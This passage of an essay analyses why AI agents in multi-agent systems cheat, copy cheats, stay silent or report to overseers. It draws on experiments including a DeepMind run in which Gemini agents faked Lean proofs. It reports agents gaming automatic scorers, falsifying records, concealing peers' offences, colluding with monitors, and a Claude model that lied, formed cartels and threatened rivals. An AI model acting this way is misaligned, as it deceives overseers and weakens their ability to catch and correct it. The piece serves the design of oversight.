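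The agents in these experiments didn't share a fate, so cheating can spread without loyalty or a common penalty. Once a witness has copied the cheat, an exemption for reporters won't help it unless the exemption also forgives its own offence. Copying also makes detection more likely. If ten agents cheat and the overseer has an independent 30% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 97% of the time. A silent witness then loses 97 on average under the shared penalty, which is still less than the 100 it loses by reporting without an exemption.

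However, before others copy the cheat, the shared penalty gives a witness a good reason to warn its teammates. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 when one honest agent posted a warning and 2 when two did. A warning was much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated anyway. A shared fate may encourage agents to correct one another privately, but also give them a reason to hide the cheating from the overseer.

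Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but this is untested.

### A hundred mathematicians

Some agents do object without being told to. In 2026, Google DeepMind had 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work on 71 mathematical problems in Lean, a proof-checking language. The agents had a message board, private messages and a library to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that cheats would earn nothing.

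According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour. Then one found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The method spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34.

Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that the researchers found 9% of the agents used the trick without hesitation and 5% gave in after first refusing. Another 24% refused and protested by warning others, filing bug reports or going on strike. The remaining 62% never noticed the trick. So 24 of the 38 agents that knew about it objected.

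The incentives in this experiment gave agents little reason not to object. No agent would lose anything if the organisers punished a cheater, and an honest agent stood to gain if they reopened the stolen problems. Each problem closed once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, so cheating left fewer problems for the others to solve. The agents that gave in often mentioned this competition or noticed that the threatened penalty never came. Avalon-M1's agents, which had trained on a shared reward, almost stopped reporting in two of three scenarios, but the models and tasks differ too much for the comparison to show that the shared reward was the cause.

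The protests didn't stop the cheating. Agents sent their complaints to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over, and they had no way to remove a false proof or penalise its author. They noticed the fraud because they could read one another's work, so cutting off communication would have slowed the trick's spread but also made it harder for honest agents to discover it.

### Is collusion anything more than cooperation?

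The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. "Cooperating" here means saying nothing to the police. The theory applies equally to this and to cooperation that everyone would welcome. Two agents that expect to keep working together can sustain mutual silence just as they can honest trade. Contracts and mediators would also help them.

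Some researchers conclude that collusion is cooperation that somebody dislikes, and Hammond and colleagues similarly define it as undesirable cooperation. On this view, an agent that hides a peer's offence is cooperating with the peer, while one that reports it is cooperating with the overseer. Hiding the offence counts as collusion only because we prefer the overseer. Since developers train agents to divide up work, share information and support a common plan, they should expect agents to use the same skills where nobody wants them to.

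Others argue that collusion is a secret agreement. By this definition, agents dividing up a programming task are colluding only if they would hide the arrangement from an outsider. This gives the overseer something to look for, but it doesn't match how people use the word. Friends who secretly plan a surprise party aren't colluding in any worrying sense. In the July incident, the agents showed little sign of trying to hide from people and falsified records mainly to fool an automatic scorer, yet many observers called it collusion.

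The first view is right about the incentives, because the same payoffs can support either kind of agreement. Secrecy is still a useful warning sign, and a designer can require disclosure without settling the definition. The requirement has to be specific, because an agent told to disclose everything will overwhelm its overseer with messages, and one told to disclose anything unusual has to decide for itself what is unusual.

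### What could keep agents reporting?

Suppose the overseer punishes only the offender, who loses 100 if reported and 30 on average if not. A reward above 70 then makes reporting worth more to a witness than any bribe the offender would pay. But if the reward is above 100, two agents can profit by staging an offence, reporting it and splitting the proceeds. The reward therefore has to be between 70 and 100, and a real overseer won't know these figures exactly. Reports also do little good unless somebody reads them in time, as the DeepMind experiment showed.

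Smaller groups with separate fates limit the harm one offender can do, just as they limit the harm from one agent's mistake. More importantly, a witness in another group loses nothing by reporting, so the designer can have groups check each other's work.

However, if two groups always check each other, they can agree not to report each other. Rotating the checkers makes that agreement harder to sustain. In *CoopEval*, language models cooperated much less when they changed partners every round, which would be an advantage here. Giving agents separate fates removes only the selfish reason to stay silent, so it may do little about models that protect a peer for no gain.

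Using different models can help if they fail in different ways. If three reviewers each miss 30% of cheats independently, all three miss a given cheat only 2.7% of the time, compared with 30% if they are copies that miss the same cheats. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to copy cheats that most OpenAI models copied, which supports this, but Vaid notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer would therefore need to test the particular combination. Models from different families may also share a tendency to avoid getting another agent shut down, since every model in the Berkeley study showed it.

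More monitoring won't be enough if training keeps rewarding the behaviour the monitor is supposed to catch. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that agents may then learn to hide it better or to collude with the monitor. Training agents to resist one another is also risky. After Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition.

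Individual penalties are the most direct remedy because a witness no longer loses anything when the overseer punishes someone else. They also did better than group penalties in Chapkovski's experiment when people could punish one another. But the overseer has to know who did what. This is easier with software than with people because a system can log every action, though agents may alter their logs or shift the blame. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects similar trouble when developers reward agents for their apparent contributions, because each agent then has a reason to exaggerate what it contributed and obscure how it did so.

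A designer who still wants a shared penalty can restrict it to results that the overseer measures directly, such as whether a common fund has reached its target, so that no agent can save the group by keeping quiet. For offences that only another agent is likely to see, the designer can punish the offender without changing the witness's fate.
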